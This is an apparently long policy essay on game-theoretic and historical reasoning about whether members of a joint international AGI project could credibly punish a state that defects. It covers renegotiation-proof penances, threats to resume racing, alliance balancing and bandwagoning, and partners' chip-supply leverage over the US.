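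Nuclear warning systems are also less reliable than the comparison suggests. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide that it was a false alarm. Members of an AGI project would usually have days or weeks to check a suspicious sign. They could first question the member, suspend its access while they waited for an answer, and move to sabotage only if it refused to let them in. In a short breakout, though, even these steps might use up most of the available time, and they would have to choose between striking on disputed evidence and letting the bid continue.

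## Judging whether the other members would carry out the punishment

Even after a member has turned inspectors away, the others may decide not to punish it. Sanctions would reduce their own trade, expulsion would lose them a partner, and a return to racing would bring back the danger they formed the project to avoid. If the defector offers to follow the rules again in return for forgiveness, everyone may be better off if the others accept.

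In the earlier repeated game, neither player would end the permanent punishment alone. Both would gain if they agreed to end it together, but the game leaves out that possibility.

### When everyone gains by forgiving

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that a punishment that hurts every player is implausible if the players can talk after a defection. The earlier table can show why if we subtract 1 from every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Each player then gets 2 a round if both keep the rules and 1 if both defect. A player that defects alone gets 3, and the other gets 0.

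With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the rules forever is worth 20 to each player. Defecting and then facing permanent punishment is worth only 12, so the threat looks strong enough. But once A has defected, each player would get 10 from permanent punishment and 20 from returning to the rules, which gives B a reason to forgive A. If A expects B to do so, it will defect, because defecting is then worth 21.

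Farrell and Maskin also see an inconsistency in the usual theory. If the players believe they can sustain cooperation, one defection gives them no reason to abandon it for ever.

Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin call a plan *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the players would never all prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. Permanent punishment fails this test because both players would rather go back to cooperating. A plan is *strongly* renegotiation-proof if, in addition, the players would never all prefer to switch to a different weakly renegotiation-proof plan. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently published the weaker test in the same year.

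### A penance that benefits the punishers

Members can make the threat of punishment credible by choosing a punishment that leaves the punishers better off than forgiving the defector would. For example, after A defects, A follows the rules for one round while B breaks them, and then both go back to cooperating. In that round, A gets 0 and B gets 3. B would get only 2 by forgiving A at once, so B has a reason to insist on the punishment.

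A also has to prefer this arrangement to its alternatives. If A defects, it gains 1 now (3 instead of 2) but loses 2 in the next round (0 instead of 2), so it does at least as well by keeping the rules if 2δ is at least 1, or δ is at least ½. If A refuses the penance, it gains 1 now (1 instead of 0) but has to do the penance in the next round, when it would otherwise get 2. Accepting the penance immediately is therefore at least as good for A if δ is, again, at least ½.

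*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with showing that cooperation survives renegotiation at exactly the discount factors that sustain it without renegotiation. Permanent punishment requires the same minimum discount factor, so players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma lose nothing by ruling out threats they would later cancel.

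Credible punishment is harder to arrange in other games. Farrell and Maskin generally require a punishment that leaves the defector worse off than cooperation would, even if it cheats during the punishment, and leaves the punisher at least as well off as cooperation would. Two firms that choose how much to produce can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it. If they compete on price, each needs almost a third. A firm with a smaller share has too little to lose from any punishment that its rival would want to carry out.

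Farrell and Maskin also describe a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a player under punishment can always get at least as much as the punisher. No cooperation survives renegotiation in that game, however patient the players are.

*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in the proof of the general condition and fixes it by making the condition slightly stricter. The example with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 doesn't depend on that proof.

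Economists still disagree about when players would cancel a punishment. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls the problem a longstanding challenge. Farrell and Maskin assume that once the players agree to a new plan, the old one has no force. Peter DeMarzo assumed instead that any player can later insist on returning to the original plan, and found that many more threats then remain credible. Geir Asheim pointed out that forgiving can also be risky for the defector. If both sides skip the punishment, the victim can cheat and then demand a return to the original rules, under which two simultaneous breaches go unpunished.

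A treaty could use DeMarzo's idea by letting any single member block a pardon. This would help most when the members disagree about forgiving the defector, because if they would all gain from a pardon, none has a reason to block it.

### A defector that doesn't need to come back

Penance requires the defector's consent. In the game above, a defector that refuses gets only 1 a round, because the other player defects too. Suppose instead that it can earn X a round by going on alone. With a δ of 0.9, accepting the penance is worth 18 (nothing now, then 2 in every later round), and going on alone is worth 10X. The defector accepts only if X is at most 1.8, which is 90 per cent of what it earned per round as a member, and otherwise never returns.

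The other members could offer a lighter penance, but it must still deter defection. The lightest penance that does this leaves the defector with a total payoff of 18.9, so a member that could earn more than 1.89 a round alone would refuse it. Permanent exclusion wouldn't deter such a member either.

A longer penance deters a larger temptation but drives more defectors away for good. The table shows both effects at a δ of 0.9.

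| Length of penance | Largest first-round payoff from defecting that it deters | Largest X at which the defector still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 3.8 | 1.80 |
| 2 rounds | 5.4 | 1.62 |
| 4 rounds | 8.2 | 1.31 |

In an AI breakout, a defector's payoff would probably start low and then jump. Suppose it earns 1 a round until it gains a decisive advantage and 10 a round afterwards, while members earn 2. A defector that is sure of succeeding would then accept one round of penance to rejoin only if success were at least 23 rounds away. The offer therefore works only if the other members catch the defector early. A defector close to success has no reason to accept, and the others then have to choose between punishing it at a loss to themselves and leaving it alone.

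### Why large treaties are harder to enforce

The economist Scott Barrett studied renegotiation in environmental treaties, where many countries share the benefits of each other's restraint. He found in 1994 that a treaty with no outside enforcer can keep many members only if they gain little from full cooperation. In 1999 he showed that even very patient countries can't sustain full cooperation in a large group if they can renegotiate the punishment.

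The same game shows why. Its payoffs are consistent with a setup in which everyone starts with 1, and each player's restraint lowers its own payoff by 3 but gives every player 2, including itself. If everyone shows restraint, each player gets 2 in a two-player game and 4 in a three-player game. Now suppose one of three players defects and has to do penance by showing restraint while the other two don't. Each punisher gets 3 in that round but would get 4 by forgiving, so the penance that worked for two players fails for three. With nine players, a punisher gets 3 when it could have had 16.

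One solution is to let fewer members punish. Asheim and colleagues found in 2006 that two regional climate treaties could sustain more cooperation than a single global one, because only the members of the defector's own treaty suspend their efforts. In the nine-player example, a single member could drop its restraint for one round while the defector and the others kept theirs. The punisher would get 17 instead of 16, and the defector would get 14, which would deter defection if δ is at least ½.

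This plan passes the formal test, since at least one member wants the punishment to go ahead. But the seven bystanders' payoffs also fall from 16 to 14, so they could easily compensate the punisher for stopping. Farrell and Maskin similarly doubted that their definitions suit games with three or more players, because some of the players can make their own deal. In a joint AGI project, some members might make one with the defector, especially if they are afraid of it.

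Jobst Heitzig, Kai Lessmann and Yong Zou proposed a better solution in 2011. In their scheme, a country that cuts its emissions too little must make larger cuts in the next period, while the others make smaller ones to match. Total cuts stay at the agreed level, so the punishment doesn't damage the climate, and every punisher saves money. If the defector among the nine had to provide one extra unit of restraint at a cost of 3, each of the other eight could provide an eighth of a unit less and save about 0.4.

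Members of an AGI project could copy this by making a defector hand over chips or pay a larger share of the costs. It is harder to make a defector compensate through extra restraint. A country can cut its emissions by more than it promised, but a member that has already agreed to train no dangerous models can't make up for a breach by training fewer.

### Whether the others gain by shutting a member out

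Expelling a member from a joint laboratory can benefit those who remain, because they divide the profits among fewer members. They gain if the expelled member's share of the benefits is larger than the share of the project's value that would be lost without that member. Suppose a member receives 2 per cent of the benefits and the project would lose 1 per cent of its value without it. The others would then have 99 per cent of the original value to divide instead of 98, so the threat to expel the member would be credible.

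If the same member supplied something that nobody else could replace, the others would want that member back. The Netherlands is an example, since the most advanced chip factories depend on Dutch lithography machines. If losing access to new machines cut the project's value by 10 per cent, the others would be left with 90 per cent instead of 98. They might still expel the Netherlands, but the Dutch would know that the others had good reason to readmit them quickly.

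The purpose of the project matters at least as much. A laboratory can deny an expelled member its new models, but a treaty that only limits AI can't withhold its main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, from countries outside it. Expulsion would also free the defector from the limits. Under a treaty such as MIRI's draft, the other members would therefore need the defector to rejoin, and they would have to threaten it with something other than exclusion.

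A project should probably give its members something valuable that it can take away, such as models, profits or chips. The threat of losing these benefits will probably become less effective over time. Once the project has a very capable model, the other members may be able to manage without a particular member, so they can expel it more easily. But a member that has a copy of the model or knows how to make one also loses less by leaving.

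The others could also make readmission profitable for themselves by requiring a returning member to give up part of its equity, move chips to its partners' territory and accept permanent foreign inspectors. Such terms would work like the penance in the repeated game. The member must lose more from them than it gained by defecting.

### Whether the others would resume racing

If the members formed the project because racing is dangerous, a threat to resume racing may be hard to believe. *Agreements Have a Clock* contains a condition for when a country would carry it out. The country has just learned that its rival has secretly broken the pause, and it can either restart its own programme or go on waiting. Gan shows that it restarts if

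(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y

The left side is what the country recovers by racing. Z is the value of controlling advanced AI, χ is the share of control the country expects in an open race, and p₂ is the chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The right side is the cost of racing, where c is the cost of a programme and d is the cost of a pause. The last term is the added danger of having two racers instead of one, where p₁ is the chance of catastrophe with a single racer and Y is the value of survival apart from control over AI.

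In Gan's baseline, Z is 4, Y is 1, each country expects half the control, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent with one racer and 40 per cent with two. The left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the country restarts. The country would keep waiting if the risk with two racers rose above about 53 per cent and everything else stayed the same.

At a risk of 80 per cent, the left side falls to 0.4. The extra cost of running a programme is 0.6 on its own, so the threat is not credible even if a second racer adds no danger. Gan finds a similar result using the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and cooperation for the full 36 months has a 2.3 per cent chance. In this case, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout at first, because the country that discovered it would do nothing.

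In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. This makes the threat of punishment credible after 6.1 months, but the cost of monitoring still ends the agreement at month 10.4.

Lower risks create the opposite problem. In a scenario where Gan gives a race a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for enough monitoring after 0.1 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold until month 5.3. A threat to race therefore supports an agreement best at intermediate levels of risk, where countries want to avoid a race but would still be willing to resume one.

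Abraham and colleagues are more optimistic about retaliation in their RAND report because their model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Gan's assumption that it does add danger seems more realistic if either of two hurried programmes could lose control of its AI, although a slow and careful restart might add less danger than a full race.

Gan's condition also implies that a small member's threat to race would have little credibility. With the baseline numbers, a country restarts its programme only if it expects a race to give it more than a third of the control. If countries' expectations are consistent, at most two can expect that much, and one of them may be the defector. A small member's programme would cost less than the model assumes, but it would also be less likely to succeed. Most members would have to race together, and each would first want to know that the others would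 pay their share.

### How people respond when a rival takes risks

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) gives some evidence about whether people retaliate in a race. The experiment paired participants, recruited online, as rival companies. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps, compared with one for Safe, and also earned the player more in that round, whatever the rival did.

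A race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and two players who tied shared it. But a winner could lose all its earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

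The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people, who chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. The figure was 64 per cent in the group with the lowest maximum risk and 56 per cent in each of the other two. The data supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han made before the experiment: that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

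The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it, controlling for the player's own last move and position. This suggests that many people respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own, even at some danger to themselves, which makes a threat to resume racing somewhat more believable than Gan's condition implies.

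The evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is much weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and its rival had chosen Safe, the estimated effect was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and warn against treating them as cause and effect.

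The experiment also leaves out the main reason governments might not retaliate, which is the fear that answering an Unsafe move with another would bring disaster on both sides. In the game, an Unsafe move risked only the earnings of the player who made it. The players had no agreement to enforce and couldn't negotiate after a breach, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have forgiven each other.

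### Threats and warnings

Schelling distinguished threats from warnings. A party making a threat promises to do something it would rather not do when the time comes, while a party giving a warning describes what it would do anyway. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on AI and arms races, illustrates the difference with two statements by a nuclear power. "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning, since any country would do so. A promise to answer an attack on an ally with a nuclear strike is a threat, because the strike could bring ruin on the country that launches it.

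An announcement by members of an AGI project such as "If you break the pause, we will restart our programmes" is a warning when Gan's condition holds and a threat when it doesn't. In the scenario with an 80 per cent risk, it changes from a threat into a warning after 6.1 months. The members don't need to prove their determination to make a warning believable, but they may have to show the other side what their interests are, for example by publishing their estimates of the risk. To make a threat believable, they would have to change their own incentives or give up the option of forgiving the defector.

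*Coercive Cooperation* recommends that states rely on warnings where they can, because warnings are more credible and less provocative than threats. A state could point out that an arms race might destroy both sides, which would be a consequence of the race rather than a punishment. If its rival understood that a safer arrangement was possible and still refused it, the state could reasonably suspect hostile intentions and build up its forces in response.

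The essay's payoffs make this approach look easier than it would be in practice. Each side gets 95 from cooperation, 100 from winning and −100 from losing, so a state would bid for dominance only if it were more than 97.5 per cent sure of winning. An accurate description of the odds would therefore deter almost any state. According to a footnote, the small gap between 95 and 100 reflects only material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of defeating an enemy. If winning were worth 500, a 33 per cent chance of winning would be enough to justify a bid.

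A warning about shared danger also does little to deter a government that thinks its own programme is safe. If the other members would be better off without that government, they can still credibly threaten to stop supplying it with models and chips.

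## Predicting whether members resist the defector or join it

Even when the other members would gain as a group by punishing a defector, each has to decide for itself whether to help, leave the work to the others or take the defector's side. Political scientists have long argued about which of these options states choose when one state is becoming too strong.

### What the theories predict

Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, argues that states usually *balance* (join others against a threat) and rarely *bandwagon* (side with it). How threatening a state looks depends on its total power, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive it seems. In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Walt reasons that states are safer allying with partners that could not dominate them than trusting a dominant power to stay benevolent.

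A defector from an AGI project would be powerful and would just have broken its word, so Walt's theory seems to predict that the other members would resist it. But *The Origins of Alliances* lists conditions that make bandwagoning, or joining the threat, likely. A state is likely to bandwagon when it is much weaker than the threat, when it has no allies available, or when a war is already in progress. A defector close to a decisive advantage could create similar conditions, because each of the other members would be far behind it and unsure of the others' support. Walt's theory therefore gives more reason to expect resistance early in a breakout than late in one.

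Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that Walt studied only states under serious threat, and so missed those that join the stronger side for gain. In his view, a state's choice depends on how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has compared with how much it would sacrifice to get more. Satisfied states defend the existing order, while dissatisfied ones, which he calls jackals, follow a rising power and take what it leaves them.

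Forethought's plan could lead some members to join a defector for gain. Eight of its nine founders share 15 per cent of the equity, or just under 2 per cent each on average. If a defector credibly promised one of them 5 per cent of an equally valuable project, that founder could expect to more than double its share by joining.

In *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990, summarised by E-International Relations) argue that states leave a threat for others to deal with (buck-passing) when defence seems to have the advantage, and follow their allies into war unconditionally (chain-ganging) when attack does. A state can risk letting others fight first if defenders can hold out for a long time, but not if an ally could fall within weeks.

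On this theory, each member would leave it to the others to respond while a breakout still looked slow. Members would rush to act together once it looked fast, but by then punishment might come too late.

Buck-passing can leave every member worse off. Suppose eight members face a defector, and each that takes part has an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping it. Taking part lowers a member's payoff by 1, and a win by the defector lowers every member's payoff by 10. The first member to act reduces its expected loss from a defector's win by 3, which is more than the 1 it loses by acting. The fourth reduces that loss by just over 1, but the fifth would reduce it by only 0.7, so it stays out. Four members therefore act, and the defector still has a 24 per cent chance of winning. If all eight acted, that chance would fall to 6 per cent, and every member would be better off, including the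 four that had stayed out.

Robert Powell's book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) models a third state's choice when one state attacks another. Joining the attacked state may leave the third state in a better bargaining position afterwards, because its partner is weaker, but joining the stronger side gives it a better chance of winning. Powell found no general tendency to balance against the attacker, and the third state often does best by waiting or joining the attacker. When power is shifting quickly towards the attacker, waiting becomes more dangerous, but joining the likely winner also becomes more attractive.

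### Historical tests

Walt's main evidence is a survey of Middle Eastern alliances from 1955 to 1979, in which he found that balancing was much more common than bandwagoning. Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) reaches a similar conclusion for Southwest Asia. These are the most systematic surveys in the debate, but no state in either region was about to become impossible to resist.

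*Alliance Behavior of States in Balance of Power Theory* tests Walt's ideas statistically on Europe and South America between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War. It finds that the weaker a state is, the less it tends to balance against the main threat. Distance from the threat and the number of available allies also matter. An AI breakout would weaken every other member relative to the defector at once, so this result suggests that they would be less likely to resist.

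Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011) argues that other states respond differently to a rising state as its power grows. At first, more power makes the state safer because it attracts allies and discourages attack. Past a certain point, allies desert the state and neutral states join its opponents. If it still keeps growing, it becomes too strong for any coalition to resist, and the others give in.

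Fiammenghi puts the first turning point at the level where a state holds about a third of the military capabilities in the system. He takes the figure from a study by Jack Levy and William Thompson, who found that Europe's great powers tended to form coalitions against a land power at around that level. He puts the second turning point at about 45 per cent. In theory it should be 50 per cent, where the state is as strong as everyone else combined, but coalitions waste some of their strength on coordination.

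The faster a state rises, the less time the others have to organise against it. To go from a third of the total to 45 per cent, a state's strength relative to all the others combined has to grow by about 64 per cent. If that ratio doubled every 20 years, the others would have about 14 years to organise. If it doubled every six months, they would have about four months. These numbers are rough, and AI capability is not the same as military capability. Fiammenghi accepts that balancing can fail if a state rises too fast for others to oppose it effectively.

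Levy and Thompson also found that states rarely balanced against leading naval powers, and did so even less as those powers grew stronger. A member that built data centres at home and sold AI services abroad might look more like a trading sea power than an invading army. But Fiammenghi gives this finding little weight because naval leaders such as Portugal and the Netherlands never came close to dominating other states.

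Balancing has sometimes failed completely. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies of balancing and its failure, mostly from before modern times and outside Europe. One well-known failure occurred in ancient China, where the state of Qin used bribes and separate deals for generations to break up alliances against it, then conquered its six remaining major rivals between 230 and 221 BC.

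Schweller doubts that the eventual defeat of Europe's would-be conquerors proves much about balancing. He argues that the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if Napoleon hadn't attacked his own allies and neutral states, several of which had tried to work with him. Hitler likewise created the coalition that destroyed him by invading the Soviet Union and declaring war on the United States. A more patient defector might keep its partners divided longer.

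States also often balance too late. Robert Kaufman, one of Walt's critics, cites the Western democracies' slow response to Hitler. Walt replies that Hitler's intentions were unclear before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously from March 1939. A state secretly building AGI would also have good reason to keep its intentions unclear, and the other states might not have a year to correct their mistake. Schweller argues in *Unanswered Threats* that divided states whose leaders face strong domestic constraints are the most likely to react weakly or not at all.

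Fiammenghi also warns against judging by how many states resist. Austria, Britain and Russia greatly affected Napoleon's security, while Denmark and Saxony had little effect on it. An AGI project could likewise survive the loss of several small members if the members with the chips resisted the defector, though some small members control supplies that nobody else can provide.

### Why punishment can collapse

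Opposing a defector is more dangerous than passing the buck if the defector may win and take revenge. Suppose a member that joins a successful punishment gains *a*, compared with standing aside, and a member that opposes a defector which then wins loses *b*. If the member puts the chance of success at p, it joins when pa is at least (1 − p)b, which means

p ≥ b/(a + b)

The gain *a* includes only what bystanders don't get, such as a share of the defector's forfeited equity. With a = 1, the member has to be 75 per cent sure of success if b is 3, and 90 per cent sure if b is 9.

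A member's estimate of p depends on what it expects the others to do. The table uses the earlier example, in which each of eight members has an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping the defector if it takes part. The third column shows how many of the other seven a member must expect to take part before it will do so itself. The last column shows how likely it must think each of the seven is to take part, if it is unsure what they will do and treats their choices as independent.

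| Loss from opposing a winner (b) | Chance of success needed | Others that must join | Chance that each of the others joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 46% |
| 9 | 90% | 6 | 81% |
| 19 | 95% | more than seven | impossible |

When b is 9, all eight members will join the punishment if each expects the rest to, because it then has a 94 per cent chance of success. If they come to believe that two members will stay out, the other six will stay out as well, because six members have only an 88 per cent chance of success. A rumour about two governments would be enough to cause this, even if nothing about the defector or the members' capabilities changed.

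Some punishments are more fragile than this. A chip cutoff, for example, may fail if a single supplier keeps selling. If a member were 95 per cent sure of each of the other seven, it would see only a 70 per cent chance that all seven complied, so it would stay out even with b at 3.

The example also treats the members as equals that choose at the same time. In practice, the small members would probably wait to see what the largest did, so the largest member's hesitation could matter much more than a small member's.

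### What the defector can offer and threaten

The defector can try to make its opponents expect the punishment to fail. If b is 9, it needs to persuade only two of the eight to stand aside, because the other six will then no longer think punishing it is worth the risk. If b is 3, it would have to persuade five.

Schweller thinks rewards attract followers better than threats do, and gives many examples. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV bought off nearly all the powers that had recently opposed him. He promised England £225,000 a year and some territory. After Napoleon defeated Russia in 1807, he offered the tsar new land for joining his blockade of Britain, and the tsar accepted. Hitler gave Hungary parts of Czechoslovakia, and Hungary then left the League of Nations and aligned its foreign policy with Germany's.

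Schweller chose these cases to illustrate his argument, so they don't show how often such offers succeed. Walt tested whether economic and military aid won allies in the Middle East and found that aid alone had rather little effect. But no donor there could offer a share in a technology that might transform a country's economy and defences.

An AI defector could promise access to its models, a share of the profits or protection from other states. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AGI development: protecting the facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering inducements such as technology-sharing agreements. He discusses them as ways to keep the peace, but a defector could use all three to discourage punishment.

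An offer that depends on the defector winning has much the same effect as a reprisal. Suppose opposing a winner costs a member 3, and the defector promises a reward of 6 to members that stand aside. A member that opposes it and fails now loses 9 altogether, so it has to be about 90 per cent sure of success instead of 75. (This ignores the small effect of its own choice on the outcome.)

A defector that wins may not honour such an offer. Fiammenghi argues that a rising state has reason to subsidise its rivals while they could still combine against it, and less and less reason once they can't. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player uses its earlier gains to end the game. Rivals that foresee this will refuse the subsidy and resist. If a member sees only a one-in-three chance that the defector will keep its promise, the promised 6 is worth 2, and the member needs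 to be 83 per cent sure of success.

A defector could make its offer more believable by handing over something valuable in advance, such as a copy of its current model. This would reduce its lead, and the recipient could still change sides afterwards. Even so, it might be worthwhile for a defector that only needs its partners to hesitate for a few months.

Reprisals don't have to threaten everyone either, and punishing one country takes fewer resources than punishing eight. Suppose the defector announces that the first member to impose sanctions will lose 9 and any that follow will lose 3. The first member then needs to be 90 per cent sure of success, while the followers need to be only 75 per cent sure, so each may wait for another to begin.

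Schweller warns that states forced to cooperate make treacherous allies. In 1807 Napoleon took about a third of Prussia's territory and stationed troops in the rest. In 1813, as soon as it had a good chance, Prussia joined the coalition that defeated him. A defector from the AGI project might accept the risk of betrayal if it needs its partners' obedience for only a few months, since they could be unable to rebel by the time they wanted to.

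### What the other members can do

Commitments are most useful when the members make them before anyone knows who will defect. At that point no state is threatening reprisals, and each may want protection against the others. Each member could agree to take part in a punishment once a set number of others had done the same. With b at 9, every member could safely promise to act if six others did, because seven would have a 92 per cent chance of success. None would risk acting alone. The agreement should let them all act on the same day, so that the defector can't single out whoever punishes it first.

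The pledges also have to apply early in a breakout. If the defector grows so strong that each member's chance of stopping it falls from 30 to 20 per cent, all eight together have only an 83 per cent chance, and the members would be right to break their pledges.

Members could also guarantee each other against loss. If the guarantee covers 6 of the 9 that a member stands to lose, the chance of success that the member requires falls from 90 to 75 per cent. But the guarantors would have to compensate the member after the defector has won, when they may be unable to help. An advance payment of 1.5 for resisting, kept whatever the outcome, is more reliable and lowers the required chance by the same amount. Members with the most at stake could make such payments to those most exposed to reprisals, perhaps in chips or energy supplies.

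Public votes can show hesitant members how much support a punishment has. A government that has voted for sanctions in front of its own citizens may also find it embarrassing to back out. But the defector can see who voted against it, and if the vote fails, everybody learns that the punishment is weak. The members could instead vote in secret and publish only the total. This would hide who supported the sanctions until they started, when trade figures and export licences would probably reveal it.

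A deadline can help too, if latecomers lose something they want. In 1945, the Allies decided that only countries that had entered the war against the Axis by 1 March could attend the founding conference of the United Nations. Turkey, which had wanted to stay neutral, declared war on 23 February. But by then the Allies were clearly winning. Before the outcome is clear, members may doubt that whoever set the deadline will have anything to give them.

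### Members that race instead

Members with enough chips could instead abandon the agreement and try to build the same AI themselves. MIRI concedes this in a post defending its draft treaty. If a state rushed to build superintelligence, MIRI expects the others to sabotage the project. But it says that members with their own computing hardware may stop complying and join the race if they aren't certain they can stop the project.

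The option of racing means a member must be surer that a punishment will succeed before it joins. Suppose b is 3 and racing is worth 0.5 more to a member than standing aside. The member will join only if it is at least 88 per cent sure of success, instead of 75, and in the example it would need five partners instead of three. If racing is worth more to it than a successful punishment, it won't join at all. The members with the best chance in a race also have the most chips, so the punishment would tend to lose its strongest participants first.

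MIRI fears something closer to a general collapse, in which each state races for itself, rather than the members racing together as a punishment. Each state would then have as much to fear from its former partners as from the original defector.

MIRI mainly proposes to keep hardware out of the hands of states that might defect and to make membership beneficial. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. Richer members would help poorer ones with the costs, and the US and China would pay for much of the monitoring in the early years. States outside the agreement would have no access to advanced chips, and their AI services would face import bans. MIRI concludes that building superintelligence outside the agreement would be "a visible, difficult, losing bet".

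That is plausible for a state with few chips, which is the case the post mostly addresses. It is much less plausible if the US or China defects. MIRI expects most other countries with many advanced chips to join because they depend heavily on trade and technology from the US, China or both. If either broke away, the countries that depended on it would have the most to lose by opposing it, and it could offer to keep supplying those that didn't resist.

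## Judging whether weaker partners can punish the leader

The member with the most chips is the most likely to succeed alone and the hardest to punish. That would currently be the US, which would probably also host much of a joint project.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the US had 72 per cent of AI computing power and China about 10, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries together. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put the US at about three quarters and China at 15 per cent in May 2025, but it covers clusters rather than all chips, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show whether China's share has fallen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 per cent, Europe 5 and other countries 11, leaving the US a little under 70.

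American companies also own many machines abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Models are almost as concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models from the US in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada.

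The weaker partners could therefore hardly threaten to outrun the US with the chips they have. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in the earlier examples, all the countries outside the US and China would do research half as fast as the US even if they pooled every chip. Their own projects are also small and depend on American suppliers. For instance, South Korea's government-backed A.X K1 model was trained on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security.

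### What the partners hold

The partners have much more influence over the supply of new chips. The table gives rough judgements of how soon the US would feel each cutoff and how it might retaliate.

| Partner | What it could withhold | When it would start to slow the US | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | almost all leading AI chips | within weeks | less protection against China, no American chipmaking tools |
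| South Korea | high-bandwidth memory | a few months | tariffs, threats to withdraw troops |
| Japan | chipmaking materials and tools | months for materials, years for tools | tariffs, weaker defence guarantees |
| Netherlands | extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | one to three years | no American parts for the machines |
| China | rare earths and magnets | about two months for some factories, longer for AI | tighter chip controls, tariffs |
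| Host countries | data centres | the same day | remote shutdown of the machines, no access to American models |

The US would keep the chips it already has, so apart from the loss of hosted data centres, these cutoffs mostly limit growth. That still matters a great deal, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the leader's stock would otherwise have grown at the same rate, a year after a complete cutoff it would have 40 per cent of the computing power it had expected, and after two years 16 per cent. Its research would run at about 63 per cent of the expected speed after one year and 40 per cent after two.

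The leader probably has few spare chips to use if its partners cut off supplies. CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding limit on the growth of AI computing in 2026, and new factories take years to build, so companies have good reason to use chips as soon as they arrive. A member could stockpile chips before defecting, but some chipmaking materials are harder to store. Photoresists, which are light-sensitive coatings that come mainly from Japan, usually expire within about a year.

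A Dutch embargo would take much longer to have an effect. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, but those already in factories would keep working as long as someone serviced them. Most of the factories that make American AI chips are in Taiwan, so an embargo on the US alone would miss them. ASML also gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, which gives Washington an obvious way to retaliate.

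*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that a small group of Korean and American firms supplies high-bandwidth memory. If South Korea cut off its supply, the US could still turn to its own producer, Micron. But Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. If both joined the cutoff, the US would lose most of its alternatives as well as its Korean supply.

Taiwan could punish the leader most severely by cutting off its chip supply, but it may also be the partner least free to do so. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because the company depends on equipment from America and its allies. Taiwan also needs American protection. Lawfare describes a "silicon shield", the idea that China won't risk an attack that would disrupt chip supplies. It suggests that American export controls may be weakening this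 shield by cutting China off from the most advanced chips. If Taiwan stopped supplying the US as well, Washington would have less reason to defend it.

The host countries could act fastest, but they don't hold much computing power. Even if every AI chip outside the US and China were used by American companies, losing them all would cut the computing power available to the US by a fifth and slow its research by about 11 per cent. To use the machines themselves, the hosts would also need to keep them running, and an American owner might be able to disable them remotely.

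Energy, staff and markets give weaker partners even less leverage. When war in Iran threatened oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Epoch AI judged that even a long crisis would probably not derail the growth of AI computing, though it could slow data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf. Partner governments can't easily order researchers home from American laboratories, and discouraging new moves would have less effect than it once did, since Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Closing foreign markets would hurt companies that need revenue to pay for their data centres, but a government racing for a decisive advantage could fund the data centres itself.

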